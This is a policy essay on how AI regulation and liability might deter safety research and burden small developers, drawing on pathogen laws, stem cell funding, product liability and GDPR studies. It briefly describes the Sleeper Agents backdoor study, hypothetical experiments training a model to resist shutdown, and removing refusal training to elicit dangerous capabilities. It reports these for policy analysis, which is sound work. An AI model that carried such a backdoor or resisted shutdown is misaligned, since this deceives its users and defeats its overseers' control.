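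If lawmakers kept lowering a compute threshold as dangerous models came to need less compute, it would eventually cover the researchers and small developers it was meant to exempt. A threshold of 10²⁶ that was cut tenfold every 2.1 years would fall to 10²⁴ in a little over four years. At the prices used earlier, a training run of that size costs about $1.4 million, which a large university project could afford. Lawmakers could lower the threshold for notification and testing but keep the heavier duties at the higher figure, so that a university crossing only the lower threshold would not have to apply for a licence.

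## Evidence that legal risk discourages research, and how exemptions work

The lost projects described so far are hypothetical, and AI laws are too new for there to be a record of real ones. Economists have measured some effects of similar legal shocks on biologists and medical device makers. Research usually became more expensive or shifted towards richer institutions, and some of it recovered within a few years.

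### Prison terms and security checks

In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people in the United States and killed five. Congress then made it a crime, punishable by up to 10 years in prison, to possess a biological agent of a type or quantity not "reasonably justified" by "bona fide research" or another peaceful purpose. A 2002 law required laboratories to register if they held any germ or toxin on an official list, and required everyone who handled one to pass a security check. *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* (Morse, 2015) reviews the effects of these laws. Morse co-chaired the committee that designed an earlier version of the rules, so he isn't neutral, but he discusses the critics' arguments at length.

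These laws are the closest precedent for the Sanders–Casar ban on possessing systems with certain traits. They included a research exception, which the bill's public summaries don't mention, but it didn't protect everyone. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* describes a University of Connecticut graduate student named Foral, who kept some frozen tissue infected with anthrax when he was supposed to clear out old specimens. Federal prosecutors charged him with unjustified possession, although his dean said that graduate students learn to save such samples. Foral went on studying West Nile virus at the university, but his case showed that a scientist with an honest purpose might have to prove it in a criminal court.

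Dias and colleagues (2010), whose results Morse summarises, looked for an effect of the laws by counting papers published on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. They compared these counts with the number of papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the laws didn't cover. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
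|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Costs also rose for the unregulated bacterium, so the laws can't explain the whole increase. After adjusting for that rise, the cost per paper was still about 3.7 times as high for anthrax and 1.5 times as high for Ebola. The number of papers grew anyway, because the government was spending far more on these diseases. New scientists entered the field, but many didn't stay.

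Even the adjusted figures probably overstate the laws' effect. Morse objects that the study did not account for the cost of laboratory animals and of experiments in high-security rooms. He adds that universities were making scientists pay more of their own salaries out of grants, though that should have affected *Klebsiella* research as well. A sudden, large increase in funding can also by itself reduce the number of papers per dollar, since new laboratories take years to build. The laws and the extra money came at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

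Interviews give a better idea of the burden. In *Biosecurity laws hobble research* (Grant), Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, says some researchers told her that paperwork had doubled the time their work took. Laboratories were spending research money on cameras, guards and walls. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, got clearance for the highest-security laboratory in about a month in 1998, but by 2010 a newcomer waited six to nine months to enter even a less secure one. Joint papers with foreign scientists became rarer for anthrax but not for Ebola, and nothing in the results suggests that the research as a whole moved to other countries.

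In a survey that Morse cites, 93.4 per cent of the affected scientists favoured regulating these agents, although many worried that an accidental violation would damage their careers. Their more specific complaint was that the rules treated every listed agent alike. In 2009, an advisory board recommended shortening the list or dividing it by risk. A federal panel later chose 13 agents for the tightest security, a distinction the drafters could have made when they wrote the rules most of a decade earlier.

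A university group that altered AI models under a possession ban would face much the same burden as these laboratories. The burden would be lighter for a leading AI company, which already guards its models and employs lawyers. The bigger difference is that pathogen research survived higher costs because Congress paid for them, and AI safety researchers couldn't count on public money. On a fixed budget, researchers would produce a third fewer papers if each cost 1.5 times as much, and almost three-quarters fewer if each cost 3.7 times as much.

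### When the government stops paying

In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private money. In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) estimated how much American research this displaced. They counted the later papers that cited 16 early papers in the field, separating American authors from foreign ones. They did the same for RNA interference, a method of switching off genes. It was also an American breakthrough of 1998, but the policy didn't affect it. If American citations had fallen in both fields, the cause would probably have been something other than the funding rule.

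American output fell by about 59 per cent relative to foreign output in 2002 and 2003. The shortfall averaged 29 per cent over the next four years, and by 2007 it was too small to detect. The 25 leading American universities lost less output than other institutions, an average of 33 per cent compared with 46 per cent, and almost fully recovered after 2003. They could raise money elsewhere. For example, Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million from donors by 2006. American scientists who worked with foreign partners were also less affected.

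Private money didn't remove the burden entirely, because scientists had to keep privately funded work separate. In The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage of the Salk Institute said he was limiting his effort in the field because it required fundraising and a separate laboratory with its own staff and equipment. A later article in the same magazine, *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, took the opposite view, arguing that the policy had increased stem cell funding worldwide by bringing in state governments, industry and charities.

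Both could be right, because Furman and colleagues measured American output against foreign output. If a British group took over a project that an American group had dropped, the American share would fall even though the world had lost no research. Some scientists probably also switched to adult or animal stem cells. When Furman and colleagues used research on those cells as the comparison, the American decline was clear only in 2002 and 2003, but they considered it a poor comparison because scientists could have switched to that research.

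The timing raises another doubt. American output was already down by about 51 per cent in 2001, although the policy came in August and a project usually takes six months to a year to reach publication. Furman and colleagues attribute the early fall to uncertainty after the presidential election of 2000. If they are right, people abandoned work before any rule existed, but American scientists may instead have been falling behind for some other reason.

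A funding rule of this kind would hardly affect the leading AI companies, which pay for their own research. Academics depend on grants, and the stem cell results suggest that a few rich universities would replace the money while the rest did less research. The recovery in stem cell research is a poor guide to the effects of a criminal ban, because Harvard's donors could pay for the work the government declined to fund only because it was still legal.

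The United States paused funding for a much smaller group of projects in October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories. These were "gain-of-function" experiments, which alter a virus to learn what might make it more dangerous. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the pause covered work "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. An agency head could exempt research that was "urgently necessary" to protect public health or national security.

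Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that the funding pause affected 21 projects. Officials later granted exceptions to 10 of them, all on influenza or MERS, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. The pause ended after more than three years, when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing such proposals one at a time (NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017)). Influenza researchers had agreed to a voluntary pause in 2012, which was planned for 60 days but lasted more than eight months, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*.

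So some of this work stopped for years and some resumed under an exception. The counts don't measure how much useful knowledge was lost or how much danger the pause avoided, and preventing a single escape could matter more than all 21 projects. The pause is still the best comparison for the largest AI training runs, because there are few of them and officials could examine each one. It also suggests that a pause whose end depends on new rules will last as long as the rules take to write. The Sanders–Casar pause on advanced AI would end on the same kind of condition, but the government would have to enforce that pause against companies spending their own money.

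### Lawsuits and invention

The threat of lawsuits has more varied effects than a ban or a funding cut, because a company can respond by making its products safer. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) found that higher expected liability costs were associated with more product innovation when those costs were low or moderate, and with less when they were very high. At their average level, these costs raised research spending relative to firm size by 15 per cent. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which makes sense if firms were trying to avoid lawsuits over defective designs.

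One study compared large manufacturers in the 1980s by how much each spent on liability insurance. Its weakness is that an inventive firm may pay more for insurance because its products are new, in which case research causes the liability cost rather than the reverse. Later work with a different design also suggests that liability can encourage research. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found in 2017 that American states had fewer medical device patents after they reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits, apparently because doctors had less reason to want safer equipment.

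In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (2019), the same two economists, Galasso and Luo, found a case in which liability did serious damage. They studied medical implants, which are made partly from common plastics that large chemical companies sell to many industries. In 1990 Vitek, a maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Injured patients couldn't recover much from Vitek, so they sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants followed a similar path. DuPont and other suppliers began to withdraw from the whole implant market, including devices that had never caused trouble.

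Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36 per cent relative to the rest. Approvals by the Food and Drug Administration also declined, so the fall wasn't only a change in how often companies filed patents. American firms also fell behind foreign ones, which could buy from foreign suppliers more easily, and this suggests the problem was the supply of plastic rather than a loss of interest in implants. The chemical companies' own patenting in polymers hardly changed, because implants were a tiny part of their business.

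A supplier might stop selling to customers even if their work is very valuable. In an invented example, an AI company earns $500,000 a year in profit from selling special access to safety researchers, but its lawyers expect the arrangement to cost $2 million a year in legal claims. The company ends the arrangement even though the research might have been worth $50 million to the public, because the researchers can't collect that value and use it to pay the company more.

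Congress repaired the implant market in 1998 by exempting suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the devices. Implant patents recovered gradually, four to five years later, so the damage lasted over a decade. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lack of these devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. They don't claim this was society's net loss, since some of the devices might have injured people.

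They mention AI as a field where the same thing could happen, because the harms are hard to predict and many inventors are small firms that would go bankrupt if sued. The comparison is a good one because a few companies supply the models and computing that thousands of others rely on, and they could cut off a risky group of customers without losing much revenue. But DuPont sold a plain material and couldn't have redesigned Vitek's implant, while an AI developer decides how its model behaves and can often prevent misuse. A general exemption for AI suppliers would therefore remove liability from the companies best able to reduce the danger. A narrower exemption, for supplying models to researchers who work under agreed precautions, would avoid most of that problem.

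Liability didn't have this effect on every part of the industry. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, a later study by Galasso and Luo, found no slowdown in device companies' patenting after litigation, and some evidence that lawsuits led them to develop safer products. Together, these studies give little support to the claim that liability generally stifles invention, but they do give reason to worry about very large liabilities and about suppliers who earn little from the activity that might get them sued.

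### The dispute over SB 1047

The implant case helps separate the stronger and weaker parts of Fei-Fei Li's criticism of SB 1047. She argued in *Fortune* that developers would publish less if they were held responsible for what other people did with their models. She also thought programmers would hesitate to build on an open model if its developer had to be able to shut it down. Universities can't afford to train large models and rely on the ones that companies release, so in her view they would lose the tools for research and teaching. Other critics, including the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, made similar points about open-source software.

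Wiener pointed to the bill's cost threshold and answered that developers would only need to be able to shut down copies they controlled. Academics were also divided. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, supported the bill. The bill also included a plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which could have given university groups access to machines they couldn't buy. SB 53 kept that plan.

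Wiener's reply rebuts the claim that universities would have had to comply, because no ordinary academic project costs close to $100 million, but it doesn't rebut the claim that the bill would have reduced the supply of models to academics. Under SB 1047, the original developer would have remained responsible for modified versions unless someone else spent more than $10 million on the changes. A company deciding whether to publish a model would have had to consider every cheap modification a stranger might make, and it would have earned nothing from the academics who downloaded the model. DuPont stopped selling to implant makers for much the same reason.

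This doesn't prove that Li was right, and nobody can check because the bill was vetoed. The bill required reasonable care, not perfect safety, and a company that gives models away to attract programmers or weaken a competitor may have good commercial reasons to keep doing so.

SB 53 has been in force only since January 2026, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models only since August 2025. No published study appears to have isolated the effect of either on research. The method that Furman and colleagues used needs several years of citations and a comparison field that the law doesn't affect, which is hard to find because almost every science now uses AI. SB 53's effect would be particularly hard to measure because most of the developers it covers were already publishing safety documents before it passed.

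The closest European example is Meta's 2024 licence for its Llama 3.2 models, which denied developers based in the EU the right to use the versions that process images. Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation, but the dispute at the time was mainly about using personal data for training, which is a matter for privacy law, so the case is poor evidence about the AI Act. It does show that a large supplier may withhold a model from a whole region and that researchers lose access along with everyone else.

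### The safety research most exposed to a ban

None of the transparency laws forbids safety experiments, but a ban on dangerous capabilities could, because researchers often have to produce a capability before they can study it.

Carefully testing a model for hazardous abilities can leave the testers with a more dangerous system than the one they started with. To find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, they try to get the best performance they can, because a weak result means little unless they tried hard. They may undo the training that makes the model refuse, or connect it to other software.

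The university group's plan to give a model a fault on purpose also has real precedents. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a team led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The researchers could be sure of this because they had planted the fault. When a detector finds nothing in an ordinary model, researchers can't tell whether the detector failed or the model has no fault.

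This work would probably face the most legal risk under a law that bans traits, but it is also among the easiest to exempt safely. Many of the experiments use models far weaker than those already on the market, so a model that escaped would usually do little harm.

Outsiders who test commercial models have a different problem, because the company can close their accounts or sue them for breaking its terms of service. This threat exists without any AI law, so rejecting SB 1047 did not remove it.

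### Outside testers and company rules

Computer security researchers have faced similar legal risks for decades. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts breaking the digital locks on copyrighted software. Companies have used or threatened to use both laws against people who found flaws in their products. The evidence that this discourages research consists mostly of individual cases and requests for exemptions, with no figure comparable to the 36 per cent fall in implant patents. Security research has clearly continued, and many companies now pay outsiders to report flaws. In 2022 the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research.

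Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argued that AI research needed similar protection. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws before someone malicious does. They reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts of researchers working in the public interest. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did this most often. It repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its system could reproduce copyrighted film images, and the artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscription fees. Researchers may need the same account for all of their other work, so a suspension can disrupt much more than one project.

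Longpre and colleagues also described subtler effects. Some researchers chose milder problems than the ones they thought most important, such as testing text when images would have been more offensive. Others shared their findings only with friends. Much of the research focused on Meta's Llama models, partly because researchers could run them on their own machines without an account they could lose.

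This evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors, who were arguing for a policy, and their colleagues. They also acknowledge a bias in the opposite direction, because people who had been scared away from the subject weren't in the discussions. This is good evidence that some researchers changed their plans, but it gives almost no indication of how many did.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" (2024) proposes that AI companies make two promises. A legal safe harbour would stop a company from suing researchers who followed its published rules, such as respecting users' privacy and keeping a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts, either through advance approval by a university or another independent body, or through an appeals process after a suspension. The most important condition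 of the legal promise is that the company can't be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. When the paper was published, Meta and Anthropic reserved that power for themselves. A company can't promise immunity from criminal law, so the government would have to grant protection to a researcher who, for example, caused a model to produce illegal images.

OpenAI widened its policy to cover academic research on model safety after seeing a draft, although Longpre and colleagues found the new wording somewhat ambiguous. Hundreds of people then signed an open letter in support. Researchers had also petitioned for an exemption from section 1201 so that they could study bias in generative AI. The Librarian of Congress refused in October 2024, reasoning that their difficulties came mainly from the companies' control of their platforms. That probably described the problem correctly,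 but the researchers' difficulties remained.

The most substantial response has been the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to giving independent evaluators free access to their riskiest models and promise not to sue evaluators who meet listed conditions. They normally can't delay publication by more than 30 working days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. The code meets much of what Longpre and colleagues wanted, since the conditions are public and a company can't add new ones after an embarrassing result. However, the companies still choose which evaluators get this access. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 follow-up by Longpre and others, proposed standard forms for reporting flaws and a shared centre to distribute the reports, because a flaw in one company's model often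 appears in other companies' models.

No figures yet show whether these steps have reduced the number of researchers who lose their accounts or give up projects. The comparison with computer security is close but imperfect, because a security researcher can often buy a device and test it at home, whereas the most capable AI models run on their developers' computers. Compared with security researchers, AI researchers therefore benefit less from a promise not to sue and more from a promise of access.

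### Four ways to exempt research

A legislature that wanted to ban dangerous systems without stopping safety research could exempt research from the law, license particular projects, give binding answers in advance about whether a project is legal, or protect people who can show afterwards that they acted in good faith. All four approaches would have to deal with the overlap between safety work and capability work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed it partly to make AI follow human wishes, and it later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success.

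The EU AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems or models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. It also excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market or enters service, except for tests in real-world conditions. A university group can rely on the first exclusion without filling in a form, so its lawyers can decide easily as long as the group doesn't turn the model into a product.

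These exclusions suit a law about products, but the same wording would leave a large gap in a law meant to prevent superintelligence, which would need to cover work inside laboratories. A company could build a system that automates AI research and truthfully say that it used the system only for research. It could also keep a model in "testing" for years while its engineers gave it more and more of their real work. The EU counts a company's own use of a system as putting it into service, but it isn't obvious when a trial on genuine tasks becomes ordinary use.

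**Licences for named projects** let officials approve a specific experiment by specific people, as they did with the exceptions to the gain-of-function pause. Because officials see the plan before work begins, they have the best chance of spotting a commercial project labelled as safety research. Licences are also the slowest option. If approval took as long as Hensley's laboratory clearances, a researcher would spend six to nine months of a two-year grant waiting.

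A large developer could still abuse a licence by asking to build an extremely capable agent for safety testing, then using what it learned in its next product. It would probably also write a better application than the university. The licence could limit this abuse by fixing the amount of computing, requiring the company to delete the model afterwards, and barring it from using the results commercially until officials had seen them. The last condition would be hard to enforce because the company's engineers would still remember which methods worked.

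In an **advance ruling**, an agency tells a researcher in writing whether a planned project is lawful. American tax authorities have long given taxpayers such rulings. A ruling removes the uncertainty that keeps people well short of the legal limit, without permitting anything the law forbids. In the earlier example, a favourable ruling would cut the researcher's expected penalty from 16 units to almost nothing, and the project would go ahead if applying cost less than the 9 units the researcher stood to gain.

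A developer could describe its project narrowly, get a favourable ruling and then do something broader. It could also submit a series of small steps, each harmless alone, that together added up to a forbidden system. A ruling should therefore cover only the facts in the application, and it should lapse if the system turns out to be much more capable than the applicant predicted. If the agency published its rulings without names, other universities could rely on the reasoning without applying for their own. The agency would need enough technical staff to rule quickly, or researchers would be no better off than under a licence.

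**Good-faith safe harbours.** A safe harbour lets researchers start immediately and defend their conduct later if anyone objects. This suits testing by outsiders, who often find a flaw by accident and can't apply for permission first. How well it protects them depends on its conditions. Foral faced a criminal charge even though the law had an exception for bona fide research. A lawyer can approve research much more easily under a specific condition, such as "keep the model off the internet and report the result within 90 days", than under a vague one, such as "act responsibly".

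It is also the easiest exemption for a large company to claim falsely, because nobody reviews the project until after it may have done harm. If a system escaped, the company could produce a file of memos describing the project as a safety study. Requiring a short notice before the work starts would make false claims harder. A duty to share the findings would also help, because a company seeking a commercial lead usually wants to keep its methods secret. Some findings would be too dangerous to publish, such as a reliable way to make a model design a pathogen, so researchers would need a government office that could receive them in confidence.

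The table applies these designs to three projects under a hypothetical ban on dangerous traits.

| Exemption | University trains a small model to resist shutdown | Outsider tests a commercial model | Large developer builds a research agent as a "safety study" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research exclusion | Starts at once | Lawful, but the company can close the account | Probably exempt for as long as the agent stays in-house |
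| Licence | Starts after months of waiting | Needs the licence and the company's consent | Exempt only if officials accept the plan |
| Advance ruling | Starts once the answer arrives | Lawful, but the company can close the account | Protected only for what it disclosed |
| Good-faith safe harbour | Starts at once if the conditions are specific | Safe from lawsuits; keeps the account only if the rule covers suspensions | Starts at once and argues its case later |

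No single design handles all three well, but the projects differ so much in scale that one law could treat them differently. The academic modification in the earlier example took about 10²¹ operations. An automatic exemption for modifications below 10²² would allow ten runs of that size, yet that limit is one ten-thousandth of the computing needed to train a new model at California's threshold. Larger projects would need a licence, a reasonable burden for a company that can afford the computing. Outside testers would get a safe harbour that also protected their accounts.

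The automatic exemption is weakest for open models that are already powerful before anyone modifies them. A small amount of further training can bring out abilities that cost someone else hundreds of millions of dollars to create, so the exemption should also require researchers to keep the modified model in a closed system and not release it. Safety researchers at the largest developers would face most of the delay under this arrangement, because they work with the most capable models and their projects are the hardest for officials to distinguish from the company's ordinary product research.

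## Compliance costs for small and large developers

A research exemption does not help a startup that wants to sell a product. Such startups usually object to the cost of compliance, because they may have to do much of the same legal and technical work as companies thousands of times their size.

### Why fixed costs weigh more on small firms

Some compliance costs are about the same for every firm, such as reading the law and writing a safety policy. Others grow with the business, such as investigating complaints. If K is the fixed part, R is annual revenue and k is the extra cost per dollar of revenue, the total cost is K + kR. As a share of revenue, that is

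K/R + k.

The term k is the same for every firm, while K/R shrinks as a firm grows. The table uses invented values of $500,000 for K and 0.1 per cent for k.

| Annual revenue | Fixed cost | Cost that grows with revenue | Total | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $500,000 | $5,000 | $505,000 | 10.1% |
| $500 million | $500,000 | $500,000 | $1 million | 0.2% |
| $50 billion | $500,000 | $50 million | $50.5 million | 0.101% |

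The largest company pays 100 times as much as the smallest in dollars, but only a hundredth as much as a share of revenue. A startup with no revenue must pay K from its investors' money before anyone knows whether its product will sell.

Large firms' fixed costs are higher in practice because they have more products and more complicated systems. MIT Sloan cites survey estimates that complying with the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), costs small and midsize firms $1.7 million and larger firms up to $70 million. If a smaller firm had revenue of $50 million and a larger one $10 billion, compliance would cost the smaller firm 3.4 per cent of its revenue and the larger firm up to 0.7 per cent. That gap is narrower than the one in the table, but the smaller firm still spends a larger share of its revenue.

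A fixed compliance cost can be justified even when it is a heavy burden on small firms. An airline that can't afford to inspect its engines shouldn't fly, however small it is. The argument that the cost over-deters is stronger when it pays for paperwork that prevents little harm, or when a small firm's product could do much less damage than a large firm's.

Firms also pay to find out whether a law applies to them. Suppose a law covers 50 firms out of 1,000, and each of the 1,000 spends $10,000 on legal advice to learn whether it is covered. The 50 then spend $100,000 each on compliance. Legal advice costs $10 million in total and compliance costs $5 million, so the 950 firms the law doesn't cover pay most of the combined cost. Exempting small firms spares them the cost of complying, but they still have to pay for legal advice if the exemption is unclear.

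The EU AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, including those used for hiring and credit scoring. *Design of a Quality Management System* (2024) notes that it can be very hard to tell whether a system counts as high-risk, for example in software for lawyers. Online "compliance checkers" now offer a cheap assessment. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) analysed 48 reports from these tools and explains why they appeal to small firms and individual developers who lack legal expertise. If a checker wrongly classifies a startup as exempt, the startup could end up paying far more than it would have paid a lawyer.

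### What happened after GDPR

GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, is the best-studied precedent. It covers firms anywhere that process EU residents' personal data and gives small firms few exemptions. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of annual revenue, whichever is larger.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47 per cent. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. More than a third complained that they didn't know the regulation's details.

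The fall in new apps worried Janßen and colleagues more than the withdrawals. Developers know how many people use their existing apps and will normally withdraw only unpopular ones, but nobody can reliably predict which new apps will succeed. A law that discourages launches therefore also prevents some successful ones. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total number of new apps. The economists used a model of demand to estimate that consumers would eventually lose about 32 per cent of the benefit they got from the app market. They didn't subtract the value of better privacy, so the estimate doesn't show whether the law was worthwhile.

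Oxford computer scientists Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, attributed much of the disappearance of apps to Google, which was removing outdated apps and apps that broke its privacy rules at about the same time. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in late March 2018, almost two months before GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and the number in its store fell by only about a tenth afterwards, having already been falling before.

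This objection badly weakens the claim that GDPR drove out a third of all apps. It weakens the finding on new apps less, because Janßen and colleagues found that arrivals had also halved on Apple's store by late 2018. However, arrivals on both stores began to fall well before the law took effect. Janßen and colleagues think developers were anticipating the law, but developers may also have been running out of easy ideas. The survey is harder to dismiss, because Google's clean-up wouldn't lead developers to blame new legal requirements, and because the survey missed anyone who had already quit the business.

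GDPR also seems to have discouraged investment in European technology ventures. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared these ventures with American ones. The final version used deals from January 2014 to April 2019 and found that the monthly number of European deals fell by 26.1 per cent relative to the American number, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The fall was larger for ventures up to three years old (30.3 per cent) and for early-stage deals (34 per cent), which fits the fixed-cost model.

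This kind of comparison can exaggerate the total loss. If Europe and the United States each had 100 deals and investors moved 10 from Europe to the United States, Europe would have 90 and the United States 110. Europe would appear 18 per cent behind, although the total number of deals had not changed. The data also end less than a year after the law took effect. Wagman disclosed support from the group Data Catalyst, whose head of research publicised the findings as a warning about government limits on data.

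Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked which companies supplied more than 27,000 popular websites with advertising, audience measurement and similar services throughout 2018. Their software visited the sites as a French user. A week after GDPR took effect, the sites had cut their use of suppliers by 15 per cent. They mostly kept the big ones, especially Google and Facebook, so market concentration rose by 17 per cent. Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration increased.

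Both changes had disappeared by the end of 2018 for suppliers as a whole, although the advertising market was still 6.3 per cent more concentrated. Websites may have stopped worrying about fines, because regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry until late 2020. Johnson and colleagues put most weight on the first weeks because they had no clean comparison group and the use of suppliers had been growing for years.

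For the average firm, the burden of the GDPR may have been modest. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) used seven years of records from a cloud-computing provider. It found that European firms reduced the data they stored by 26 per cent relative to similar American firms, as if data had become 22 per cent more expensive, but their total production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. The method mainly captures costs that rise with data use, so it would miss most of a startup's legal bill, and it excludes firms that never opened.

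The GDPR evidence gives good reason to expect that a broad law without size exemptions will discourage new firms, at least for a year or two. That evidence is more relevant to the AI Act's high-risk rules than to SB 53, which exempts nearly every small developer.

### French firms with 49 employees

Exempting small firms can give them a reason to stay small. French firms with at least 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of payroll, create a health and safety committee and meet several other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and estimated that these rules cost as much as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. They estimated the welfare loss at 3.4 per cent of GDP, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely. Workers lost most, while small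 firms, protected by the exemption, were the main beneficiaries.

Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found that firms just below the limit of 50 employees were unusually unlikely to innovate. When demand grew in their export markets, most firms innovated more, but firms just below the limit responded much less. They estimated that the rules reduced total innovation by 5.7 per cent, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 per cent. The loss was confined to minor improvements, because a firm that expected to cross the limit anyway had reason to try for a breakthrough large enough to justify the added burden.

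*Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) reports that many French employers understate their size on tax forms. The cluster of firms with 49 employees appears in the tax data but not in figures rebuilt from individual social security records. If firms avoid the rules by misreporting, they have less need to stay small, so the real cost may be lower than the other two studies suggest.

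### What the AI laws cost

Estimates of the cost of complying with the EU AI Act differ by a factor of ten. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, says the European Commission estimates a cost of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats the often-quoted figures of up to €400,000 to make a system compliant and up to 17 per cent in added development costs.

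The 17 per cent comes from a 2021 study for the Commission by a team that included the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. The €400,000 comes from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act. That roughly equals the 2021 study's highest figure for setting up a quality management system, €330,000, plus €71,400 for a year's maintenance. Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung, who worked on the Commission's study, replied that critics had misused the study. They said that the 17 per cent applied only to high-risk systems from firms that were not already doing any of the required work, and that many firms would already have a quality management system.

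The two ends of the range therefore apply to different firms. A maker of medical devices has had to run a quality management system for years, so it may pay little beyond the cost of each new product. A new company that ranks job applicants might have to build one from scratch. If it had €10 million in revenue and a 10 per cent profit margin, €400,000 would take 40 per cent of its annual profit, while €40,400 would take about 4 per cent. All these figures are forecasts, because the high-risk duties don't begin until December 2027.

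Many AI startups don't make high-risk systems. A company with an ordinary chatbot must tell people they are talking to a machine. According to Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, this duty has applied since August 2026, whatever the system's risk class. Meeting it costs much less than a quality management system.

No comparable estimate appears to exist for SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. As a rough guide, five full-time compliance staff at $400,000 each would cost $2 million a year, or 0.4 per cent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold where most of SB 53's duties begin. With a 20 per cent profit margin, the company would recover that cost with $10 million in extra revenue. A fast-growing AI company could earn that within weeks, so few would hold back their growth as the French firms did. Companies would have a much stronger reason to stay below the threshold if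 crossing it meant waiting months for permission to release a model.

### Reliefs for small firms in Europe

The AI Act caps fines for small firms at a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is lower, while for larger firms the higher limit applies. A startup with €2 million in turnover that broke one of the Act's prohibitions would face at most €140,000, which is 7 per cent of its turnover, rather than €35 million. This makes a mistake much less likely to ruin the firm, but it doesn't reduce the compliance cost K, which an honest firm pays even if it is never fined.

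Other measures reduce the cost of complying or finding out what the law requires. A regulatory sandbox lets a company develop and test a product under an authority's supervision. Participants who follow the authority's guidance in good faith avoid administrative fines but are still liable for any harm they cause. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) describes the help that Article 62 offers small firms, including priority access to sandboxes, training and standard templates. The Commission also runs a service desk with its own compliance checker.

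The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for uses such as hiring and by a year for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the package also cut the information that providers must register and ended the compulsory template for their monitoring plans. "Small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million, now also qualify for simpler documentation, adapted quality systems and lower fines. For a small mid-cap with €150 million in turnover, the maximum fine for a forbidden practice is €10.5 million, but the cap rises to €35 million if the firm outgrows the category. This creates a threshold a little like the French one.

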